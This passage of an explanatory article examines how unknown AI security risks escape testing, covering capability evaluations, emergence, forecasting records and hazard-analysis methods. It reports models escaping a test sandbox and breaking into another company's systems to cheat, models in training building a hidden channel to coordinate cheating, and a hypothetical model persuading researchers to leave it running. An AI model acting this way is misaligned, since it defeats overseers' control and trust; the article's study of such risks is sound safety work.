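# Unknown security risks from AI: finding dangerous capabilities before the threats are known

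## What is an unknown security risk?

An unknown security risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a way for an AI model to cause or enable serious harm that nobody has yet described, so nobody has built a test for it. The harm can come from a person who uses the model to attack others, or from the model's own actions. Researchers worry about such risks mainly in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and cryptography. The risks arise because developers train a general-purpose model on broad data and tasks and find out afterwards what it can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) warned that models trained this way often have abilities that their developers neither sought nor foresaw. Several leading developers now publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how they find, measure and limit severe risks from their most capable models. These policies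 rely heavily on testing, which requires testers to know what to test for.

One of the clearest cases of a missed danger comes from a drug company. In 2021 the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak at a conference about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company had software that designs candidate drugs and lowers the score of any molecule it predicts to be toxic. To prepare the talk, the staff changed the software to raise the score for predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours, on an in-house server, it generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. These included known chemical warfare agents, which surprised the team because the training data contained none. The software also generated new molecules that it predicted to be more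 toxic than the publicly known agents.

Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published the story in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, and Ekins's slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, reproduce it. "The thought had never previously struck us," the four wrote about misuse. They had spent decades predicting toxicity in order to avoid it, and even their projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not alarmed them. The toxicity was only predicted, and nobody made any of the molecules, as King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) points out. The company already had the generator and the toxicity models, but it had not considered their misuse until chemical weapons specialists raised the question.

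### Capabilities, affordances and threat models

A capability is something a model can do when people prompt it, equip it and run it well enough, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophers' version, in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A chatbot that refuses to write malicious code may therefore still be able to write it, and a model that fails under one prompt may succeed under another. Shevlane and colleagues note that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to write out its reasoning. Until then, this was a latent capability, meaning that the model had it but no test or user had brought it out. Elicitation means bringing out such abilities with prompts, tools,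 further training or more computing time.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) defines affordances as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that an environment offers an AI system. It treats permissions, meaning what the system is authorized to do with those resources, separately. For simplicity, "affordance" here covers both, including tools, internet access, a password, and the right to run code without asking. A model has the same capabilities in a chat window as inside a company's network, but it can do far more damage in the network.

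A threat model describes a specific path to harm, including who or what acts, the steps they take, their target and the capabilities they need. For example, a gang without a programmer could use an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's remote-access software, then to write the code that locks the patient records. This is more specific than the worry that "criminals could use AI for hacking", so a tester can check whether a given AI model could carry out each step.

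Whether an AI capability is dangerous depends on the path from that capability to harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares this path to a ladder. Every actor already has some rungs, such as money, expertise, materials or access, and AI matters through the rungs it adds. On this account, a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Biology shows that a model can help with planning without meeting this condition. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage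 work.

The drug-discovery case drew an objection of this kind. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the spectre of AI-invented chemical weapons "unreasonable", arguing that the world already has enough chemical agents. If manufacture is the hard part, 40,000 more designs do little to help anyone build a weapon. Urbina's team thought manufacture was less of a barrier, since many companies synthesise chemicals to order and, in the team's view, regulators barely supervise them. The objection has force against the more alarmed readings of the team's paper, but it concerns the size of the danger, which the software's makers had not yet considered.

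If danger is defined by a path to harm, nobody can call a capability dangerous until someone has described that path, even if the capability is already dangerous. An unknown risk is a risk that has no threat model and therefore no test.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model has a given dangerous capability and to what degree. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the aim is to find out whether models have capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security, for instance by helping with weapons of mass destruction or advanced cyberattacks. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine capabilities to look for, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and "self-proliferation", which includes breaking out of the computer environment that holds the model. They kept these tests separate from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model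 is inclined to use its abilities harmfully, but even an obedient model can be dangerous if someone misuses it.

### What people can fail to know

People can be ignorant of the capability, of the threat, or of both.

| | Known threat (someone has written a path to harm) | Unknown threat (nobody has) |
|---|---|---|
| **Known capability** | Finding and exploiting flaws in software. An ordinary test reaches this. | Drug-design software that can seek toxicity, as its makers saw it before the Spiez invitation. A test may measure the skill, but nobody reads the score as a warning. |
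| **Unknown capability** | OpenAI's models escaping a sealed test environment in 2026. An ordinary test can reach this if elicitation is good enough. | Models in training setting up a channel among themselves in order to cheat. An ordinary test reaches this only by luck. |

The escape is the most dramatic of the four examples, and it is easy to put in the wrong cell because the vulnerability was unknown but the threat was not. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal test of hacking skill had escaped their isolated environment. By the company's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, they exploited a zero-day vulnerability (one that the software's maintainers do not yet know about), reached the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, for information that helped them cheat on the test. Escape from the local environment through a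 vulnerability in the underlying system was already on the list that Shevlane and colleagues published in 2023. No one had established that these models could do it in that environment, but a tester could have used the 2023 list to decide to check.

The channel that models used to cheat during training is a better candidate for a danger that nobody had named. According to one timeline reported by CSIS, models in training were accidentally given impossible tasks some weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. They used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat, though nobody had told them to hack. OpenAI discovered the cheating after it caused an outage, then patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. The models recreated the channel within days.

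Even this example fits its cell only loosely. Shevlane and colleagues had mentioned collusion between AI systems as something to check for, but this particular path, from an impossible task to a shared channel to a break-in, seems to have been missing. How specific a description must be to count as a threat model is a matter of judgment. If a heading as broad as "AI systems misbehave" counted, the right-hand column would be empty, and the heading wouldn't help testers. Nobody can give a current example for the bottom-right cell, because a danger that someone can describe no longer belongs there.

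The drug-design case is also borderline. The company knew that its software could score toxicity and could design molecules to optimize a score, but it had not connected these facts, and the output surprised it.

Ordinary tests stay in the left-hand column because testers start from a harm, work back to the skills it would take and write tasks for those skills. A clean result therefore covers only the threats that the testers had in mind. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* lists "unknown threat models" among the limits of testing. Three years later, *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on automated audits of AI agents, still describes earlier work as testing isolated capabilities in "researcher-designed scenarios". Red teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries and deliberately search for harmful behaviour, allows a wider search. Open-ended testing drops the fixed list of tasks to look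 for behaviour that nobody specified.

IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, mentions threat modelling, capability evaluations and incident reporting as practices to layer. In the table, threat modelling moves a danger from the right-hand column to the left, and evaluation moves it from the lower row to the upper. Incident reports can cover dangers in any cell, but only after something has gone wrong.

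### Risk, uncertainty and the missing list

Economists have a related vocabulary for ignorance, which separates a lack of odds from a lack of ideas. Suppose an insurer lists everything that could go wrong, and gives each event *i* a probability *pᵢ* and a loss *Lᵢ*. The expected loss is

*E* = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … + *pₙLₙ*

In the easiest situation, an insurer knows everything that could go wrong and the odds of each. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved the word "risk" for this situation, in which people can work out from calculation or past statistics how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. Knight explained that a business making many ventures of the same kind can treat the losses as a fixed cost, without needing to foresee any single one. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, give the example of liver damage from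 a new medicine. Doctors know what the damage looks like and what it costs, but not how often a given dose causes it.

Knight's "uncertainty" is the state in which people can list the possible events but have no basis for estimating their odds, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others. An AI-assisted biological attack is a rough example. The threat is widely recognized, but there is no series of past cases from which to estimate its frequency. The fit is imperfect because, as Carpenter and colleagues point out, it is unclear what a weapon designed with AI help would look like.

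In the third state, the list itself is incomplete. Carpenter and colleagues call this "radical uncertainty", a term from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, and argue that it describes the most advanced AI, where many possible harms have been neither observed nor imagined. Knight had touched on this state when he ended a list of the factors in uncertainty with occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

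This state is worse than the others because the insurer can't see what is missing. A missing probability leaves a visible gap in the formula, but when a whole event is missing, the insurer can still compute the sum and gets a total that is too low. The insurer can add a line called "anything else" and give it a probability, which is more honest than leaving it out, but there is no specific loss to estimate or test to build for that line. A dangerous-capability evaluation can improve an estimate of a *pᵢ*, but someone has to think of an event, or discover it by accident, before it can be added to the sum.

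Identifying a risk does not establish how likely it is. After the Spiez talk, the company recognized AI-designed poisons as a danger, but nobody could say how likely an attack with one was. The danger had moved from radical uncertainty to Knightian uncertainty, in which the threat is known but its probability is not.

### Unknown to whom?

The popular name for missing events is "unknown unknowns". Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made it famous on February 12, 2002, when a reporter asked about the lack of evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. People in American defence procurement were already using the phrase by the late 1960s for technical problems in complex weapons systems, and the industry shortened it to "unk-unks". Rumsfeld's wording was "the ones we don't know we don't know", and the "we" is easy to overlook, but it matters because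 a danger is always unknown to particular people.

By definition, maintainers do not know about a zero-day vulnerability, but an attacker may have been using it for years. If the timeline is right, OpenAI had found its models' channel before the attack on Hugging Face, which presumably had not heard of it. In the drug-discovery case, the arms-control specialists had a question they lacked the software to answer, and the company that had the software had not considered the question. Nobody can say whether a third party already had both.

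Disclosing a danger can inform attackers as well as defenders. Ekins recounts that the Spiez Laboratory reviewed the paper before submission, that the authors removed some details, and that the editor and reviewers then removed more. Publication took five months. Later in 2022, the company was talking to White House staff and received a call from the FBI. Ekins credits the paper with drawing more attention to misuse, but he still asks in the slides whether it should have been published.

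This kind of secrecy also limits what anyone can claim about a method for finding unknown dangers. Attackers do not publish their ideas, and laboratories withhold some of theirs. Researchers who report finding an unknown danger can show at most that, when their search began, they had not identified it and it did not appear in the literature available to them.

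## Why are threats from new AI models hard to foresee?

Even a developer with full access to its own models can find that an accurate assessment goes out of date within weeks. On March 6, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which reported that the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in the Firefox web browser in two weeks. The team then tested whether the model could turn flaws into exploits, meaning working attacks. An attempt counted as a success only if the model read and wrote a file on the target system, as an attacker would. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. The team concluded that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them", and that this gave defenders the advantage.

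On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the Firefox experiment for *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. The new model produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

The 181 successes show that Mythos Preview could exploit flaws reliably, more than that it could exploit many different ones. Anthropic's system card, a long technical report on the model, describes a benchmark of 250 trials in which almost every success used the same two flaws, both since patched. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage from such flaws, so a working exploit would be only one part of a real attack. But when testers removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws,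 while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, unreliably.

A broader test had similar results. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that automatically tests widely used software. The company grades the worst crash a model can cause on a five-level scale, from a simple crash to complete control over what the program does next. From about 7,000 starting points, Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. The newer Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a little more than twice as many, and a handful at the third and fourth. It also reached the fifth level, which Opus 4.6 never did, on ten fully patched programs.

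Some people saw this coming. Ben Asher and colleagues had warned in March that the gap between finding and exploiting flaws was unlikely to last long. Anthropic staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24, ten days before the March post. Shevlane and colleagues had already included cyber-offence in their 2023 list of dangerous capabilities. But outsiders could not tell from the published results for Opus 4.6 how far the next model would get, or how soon. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview, largely because of these abilities. It says its later models, including Mythos 5.1, are stronger still.

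### Skills that nobody aimed for

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these capabilities, and that the capabilities followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders cannot check this, and it could be true even if the training data contained a lot of writing about security. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, went further than the company and wrote that the model had "taught itself" to hack, without direction from Anthropic's engineers. By Anthropic's account, its engineers did direct the training, but towards broader skills.

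New AI models can have skills that nobody planned because of how developers train language models. In the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and training strengthens whatever inside the model reduces its errors. The developer chooses the data and the objective, but not the skills the model learns. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) tested language models as simple recommendation systems, which are usually used to suggest products to customers or films to viewers. The models were not built for this task and had very little access to training data for it, but they got better at it as they grew larger.

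In security, the same skill is often both useful and dangerous. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to understand how someone could trigger it. Carlini and colleagues say the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. A reviewer looking for harmful goals in the training plan could therefore have found only ordinary ones.

### Sudden gains, and the dispute about them

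When researchers say that a model shows "emergence", they may mean that it has skills its developers did not train for, or that a skill improves sharply as models grow. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes these two claims. The best-known dispute is about sharp improvement.

Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that a model's overall performance is easier to predict than its skill at a particular task. As developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the loss, a measure of the model's average error, falls so regularly that they can predict it. Individual skills can improve much more abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version managed 8% and the 175-billion version 80%. The researchers reason that any one task is a tiny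 part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes smoothly, much as tomorrow's weather is harder to predict than the season's average.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. One of its examples is a benchmark called Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when it had one worked example to follow. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different design. But a larger model, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the redesign.

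In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mostly from how researchers keep score. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability *p*, and the answer has *L* digits. If the grader gives credit only when every digit is right, and the digits are independent, the model's score is about

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *pᴸ*

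A steady rise in *p* can then look like a sudden arrival. The same arithmetic applies to a task with 20 steps, all of which have to work:

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all 20 succeed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

From the second row to the last, the chance of success on a single step rises by nine percentage points, while the chance of success on the whole task rises by 70. At the success rate in the first row, a tester who tried the whole task 50 times would probably see no successes, and might report that the model lacked the ability.

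Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. The improvement was smooth when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. When they kept the strict grading but added many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced new "emergent abilities" in image-processing models by choosing a suitable measure. Stanford HAI suggested on the university's site that the work could perhaps put the worry about unpredictable capabilities "to bed".

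That claim was too strong. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the steps are not really independent, although assuming independence reproduces the shape of the published curves. Wei and colleagues had already considered strict grading as an explanation, and objected that jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists several tasks on which scores jump even with partial credit, including modular arithmetic and a French-English translation task.

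*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticizes continuous measures such as the Brier score, which compares the probabilities a model gives with the right answers. Lower scores are better. On a test with four options per question and the right answers spread evenly among them, a model that always picks the first option with complete confidence scores 1.5, and a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, even though neither model knows anything about the questions. The paper finds that abilities appear when the loss falls below a certain point, and that this tipping point remains when continuous measures are used.

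For security, what each side measures matters more than who is right about the curves. An intruder who completes 18 of 20 steps has usually not stolen the data, so the strict measure, which counts only complete success, better reflects the harm. A defender could therefore face a sudden change in danger even if every underlying skill had improved gradually. But partial credit gives better early warning, because it shows progress while the strict score is still near zero. Wei and colleagues similarly found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss was already improving at model sizes where the ordinary scores were close to random, although they could not use it to predict when the scores would jump.

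Prediction has since improved, within limits. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), by Schaeffer and other colleagues, describes loss forecasting as well established but the evidence on specific capabilities as less conclusive. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that skills such as copying a string appear abruptly, at a point in training that varies with the random numbers a model starts from. Each skill appears along with an attention pattern, a learned tendency to draw on particular earlier words. When researchers transplanted the pattern into an earlier version of the model, the skill appeared early. Larger models learned these patterns sooner and more often.

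If a skill depends on a known internal part, a researcher can watch for that part. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on 30 small language models of identical design. The best published method would have predicted the same date for all of them. The skill was induction, which means continuing a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. A simpler component forms first, and the order in which the models formed it almost perfectly matched the order in which they gained the skill (a rank correlation of 0.977). The warning typically came about 15% of the training run before the skill appeared. Howe also built an artificial language in which the component was useful for other reasons. In all ten runs where the skill could not develop, treating the component's formation as a warning gave a false alarm, while a stricter rule gave none. This is good evidence that some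 emergence is predictable, but Howe limits the claim to small models and to named capabilities with known precursors.

### Abilities that surface after training

GPT-3's latent ability to reason step by step shows how late a skill can be discovered. OpenAI's researchers described the model in 2020, but Wei and colleagues credit a form of this reasoning to work from 2022. The technique for eliciting it is called chain-of-thought prompting. A tester who used ordinary prompts in 2020 would have recorded a lower score without knowing that the model could do better.

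Someone who used small models to decide which techniques to test on large ones could have discarded the techniques that mattered. In the experiments that Wei and colleagues collected, chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion parameters. In one early study, training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at around 100 billion, though another team soon got the behaviour in smaller models of a different design.

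Some researchers think prompting explains most of what others call emergence. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposedly new abilities to memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which is a model's capacity to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If they are right, the effects of scale are less mysterious, but abilities are no easier to test for, because a model's score would depend heavily on what testers put in the prompt.

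In a more recent case, Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's earlier models, did better on the Firefox benchmark after testers removed the two flaws that were easiest to exploit. The default test had therefore understated what the model could do. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic guesses that Sonnet identified those two flaws as promising but could not exploit them, and examined the others properly only after those two were removed.

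### Ordinary skills in combination

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that Mythos Preview's exploits rely on well-understood techniques. The particular flaws and the ways the model chained techniques together were new. In one case, it linked four flaws in a web browser. Similarly, the drug-discovery software in the Spiez case became dangerous when its makers combined two useful functions in a new way.

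Testing every combination of a model's skills is impractical. A model with 100 skills has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Nearly all of these would be useless to an attacker, but a tester cannot know which to skip without already having some idea of the attack.

People also discard combinations that look like too much work. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, a benchmark built around 41 patched flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The benchmark divides making an exploit into 16 abilities and checks each one separately. All the models tested could at least trigger the flaws, but with the same equipment, only Mythos Preview turned any of them into full control of the program, and it did so for 21 of the 41. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's designers, recognised one of the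 model's methods. Lee had discussed the same plan privately with another expert, and the two had quickly dismissed it as too complex because they judged it by the effort it would take a person.

### A fixed model with new equipment

Users can make a model more capable by improving everything around it, even if its parameters stay the same. In the 20-step example, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time has a 12% chance of finishing the whole task. Now suppose a tool reliably detects each failed step and lets the model retry it once. If the retry is independent of the first try, both fail only 1% of the time, so success per step rises to 99% and the chance of finishing the task rises to 82%. The real gain would be smaller because retries are seldom independent, since a model that misunderstands a step may well misunderstand it again.

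Ben Asher and colleagues found that Claude works best when it can check its work with a trusted outside program, which they call a task verifier. Verifiers helped it find the Firefox flaws. Programmers call the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and controls how often it runs a "scaffold". On the ExploitBench scoreboard, only one model besides Mythos Preview took full control. It did so on two of the 41 flaws, and only with a proprietary scaffold, so a test with the standard equipment would have put its score at zero.

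Deploying a model changes both who can use its skills and how well they work. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning. A threat model that assumed an expert operator would have missed these engineers. Products can also expose more of a model than their makers intend. Ganguli and colleagues mention AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on an adapted version of GPT-3. Players discovered inputs that got it to talk about anything, which gave them access to the general model through the game.

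### What a smooth trend can tell a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster does have a smooth curve for the chance of success on each step of a 20-step task. The forecaster can calculate that the whole task reaches even odds when each step succeeds about 96.6% of the time, and can read the likely date off the curve. But small errors in the per-step forecast compound over 20 steps. A forecast that each step will succeed between 93% and 97% of the time puts the chance of completing the whole task anywhere from 23% to 54%.

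Progress may also depart from its past trend. Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability score, and its best models had been improving on it at a fairly steady rate. With Mythos Preview, the rate rose to between 1.86 and 4.3 times what it had been, depending on where the analysts placed the change in trend. The uncertainty is large, partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well. Anthropic attributes the faster improvement to advances by its human researchers but has kept the details private, so outsiders who extrapolated from the old trend could not account for those advances.

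Researchers can plot progress on a task only after they have chosen the task, broken it into steps and found a way to grade them. GPT-3's improvement at arithmetic looked gradual once Schaeffer and colleagues had chosen to test arithmetic and graded the answers digit by digit. Smooth progress helps forecasters predict when a model will be able to do a task already on their list, but it does not help them identify tasks they have overlooked. It is also a poor guide to how large a dangerous model will be, since Wei and colleagues note that better training data can make an ability appear in a smaller model.

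### The forecasting record

Forecasters have struggled even with the listed tasks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, but only slightly.

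Todd's forecasts were higher than most, but several were still far too low. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year before then. The largest error was in pure mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

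Todd gives two reasons for the low numbers. The first is that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so many of Todd's estimates fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The second reason is that Todd misread low scores. When progress is exponential, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but the smaller gain looks negligible on a chart.

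Some forecasts have been accurate. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by this point. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40%, compared with an actual score of 40.7%) and reasonably close on most other tests. The exception was Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. This is only one benchmark, so it is weak evidence that people underestimate AI's cyber skills in particular. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was solving every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran, on every attempt, and Anthropic no longer considered the benchmark informative.

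People can predict a new model's benchmark scores correctly and still not foresee the threats it poses. CyberGym, another benchmark, measures how often a model can reproduce a known flaw from a short description. Opus 4.6 scored 67% on it and Mythos Preview scored 83%. Someone who had predicted that rise exactly could not have worked out from it that successful Firefox exploits would go from two to 181.

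## How do human experts look for threats, and why do they fall behind?

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have spent decades listing what could go wrong with a system before anything does. Their methods don't require a past accident or a benchmark. A few people who know the system meet, usually with a facilitator, and work through it in a fixed order so that they consider parts they would otherwise skip. They produce a list of hazards, which they can turn into threat models and then tests.

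In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed these methods for developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that does at least as well as people on a wide variety of mental tasks.) They found more than 100 techniques and selected ten, but cautioned that these ten would not be enough for catastrophic risks.

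### Prompts for a room of experts

The loosest method is hazard identification (HAZID), a structured brainstorming session that a team usually runs early in a project. The team looks for hazards, the events that could set them off, the likely consequences and any safeguards (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). HAZID depends heavily on what the participants happen to think of.

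In the Structured What-If Technique, or SWIFT, a facilitator takes the group through a process and prompts them with "what if" questions, using guidewords about timing, amount and so on. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes a session at a service for patients who take the blood thinner warfarin. One step was to obtain the list of patients for a clinic. The facilitators asked what would happen if nobody did this, then followed each answer to its effects.

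A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is more mechanical. The team divides the system into parts and writes down what each part should do, which engineers call the design intent. It then applies a fixed set of guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "less", to find ways each part could deviate from that intent. For each deviation, the team looks for causes and consequences.

An AI coding agent is a model with permission to edit and run a company's software. One of its jobs is to download the code libraries a project needs from a public repository. The table applies four standard guidewords to that step, with invented examples.

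| Guideword | Departure from the design intent | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| No | The agent downloads nothing and writes its own encryption code. | The code has flaws that a well-tested library would have avoided. |
| More | The agent downloads libraries that the project does not need. | One of them contains an attacker's code. |
| Reverse | The agent uploads files to the repository. | Private code or passwords become public. |
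| Other than | The agent downloads a different library with a nearly identical name. | An attacker planted the library for this purpose. |

"Reverse" is the most useful of the four here, because someone reviewing a download step could easily forget about uploads. The same word would have helped Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, whose staff made their drug-discovery software dangerous by reversing how it scored toxicity. A HAZOP team could have reached that idea without starting from a threat model. This is hindsight, and the team would have had to consider deliberate misuse as well as malfunction, but the example suggests that a simple prompt can reveal a danger nobody on the team had named.

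HAZOP works less well when nobody can write down the design intent. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper on hazard analysis for robots, criticizes automated methods that start from a static list of functions such as "Navigate" and "Lift". The list fails when a robot's behavior depends on what a user asks it to do. General-purpose models have the same problem. A team can specify the coding agent's download step because the agent has a narrow job, but the underlying model has no comparable specification.

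A model can also do harm while following its instructions. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) use the term competence-based hazards for cases where a system succeeds at something people do not want. They expect these hazards to cause larger harms than incompetence does, and consider them harder to predict. Claude Mythos Preview's working exploits are an example, since the model did what the testers asked.

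### Starting from a part or from a harm

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team divides a system into elements and lists the ways each could fail, with the causes and effects. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) classes it as a bottom-up method, because the analysis begins with components. Teams often score each failure as well, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. They multiply the scores to get a risk priority number:

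*priority* = *severity* × *probability* × *difficulty of detection*

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains why this number can mislead. The scores are only rankings, so a severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. For example, two failures scored 3, 8, 8 and 8, 3, 8, with severity listed first, both get 192. If each severity rises by one point, the first total rises to 256 but the second only to 216.

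The formula is especially likely to underrate unfamiliar dangers. A catastrophic failure that the team considers very unlikely might score 10, 1 and 5, for a product of 50, while a moderate failure that scores 5 on all three measures gets 125. A team with no precedent for a danger may well give it a low probability and not consider it further.

Fishbone analysis works backward from a harm to its causes. The team writes the harm at the head of a fish-shaped diagram and draws a bone for each category of cause, such as people, equipment or management. It then keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. In Koessler and Schuett's aviation example, a tire fails because the tires do not match, and they do not match because someone replaced an old one with a newer version.

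For AI, they suggest putting a model's escape from shutdown during a test at the head of the fish. One bone would be the researchers, since the model might persuade one of them to leave it running. Another would be the testing process, which might leave the model unwatched at moments such as a change of shift. They recommend the method because it is quick and simple, but warn that it handles feedback loops badly and that a team that forgets a category will miss every cause in it. Fishbone analysis can find new paths to a harm only after someone has identified that harm.

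### What the methods miss

Hospital researchers have measured some of the gaps. Potts and colleagues had two groups assess the warfarin service on the same day, one using SWIFT and the other a healthcare version of FMEA. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and the groups had no contact. The SWIFT group found 61 risks in two hours, and the FMEA group found 72 in six.

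The two lists differed too much for both methods to have been nearly complete. Only 17 of the 61 SWIFT risks had a full match on the FMEA list, and another 11 had a partial match. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA group gave its highest rating and marked for further analysis had a full match on the SWIFT list. The researchers estimated from the overlap that the service had about 190 risks in total, so the two groups together would have missed about 80.

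Both groups also missed problems that the service already knew about. Earlier investigations had found serious risks in communication with family doctors and other services, but the groups worked from a process map that covered only what the service controlled. Someone in the FMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but the group set the question aside because it did not fit the structure, and it never reached the final list. Nobody in either group mentioned needle safety, although the clinics take blood.

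The groups were small and had different amounts of time, so the differences may come partly from who was in each group and how long they had. But a structured method should make the result depend less on who takes part.

Shebl and colleagues checked FMEA against real incidents. Two teams in two large English hospitals used it to examine how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The hospitals' database held 22 relevant incidents from the previous three years, and the teams had listed the type of failure behind 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common kind of incident, which neither team had listed.

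These were familiar drugs in the teams' own hospitals. People assessing a new AI model have far less experience to draw on, so they would probably miss a larger share, although nobody can estimate how much larger from hospital data.

### Lists that look finished

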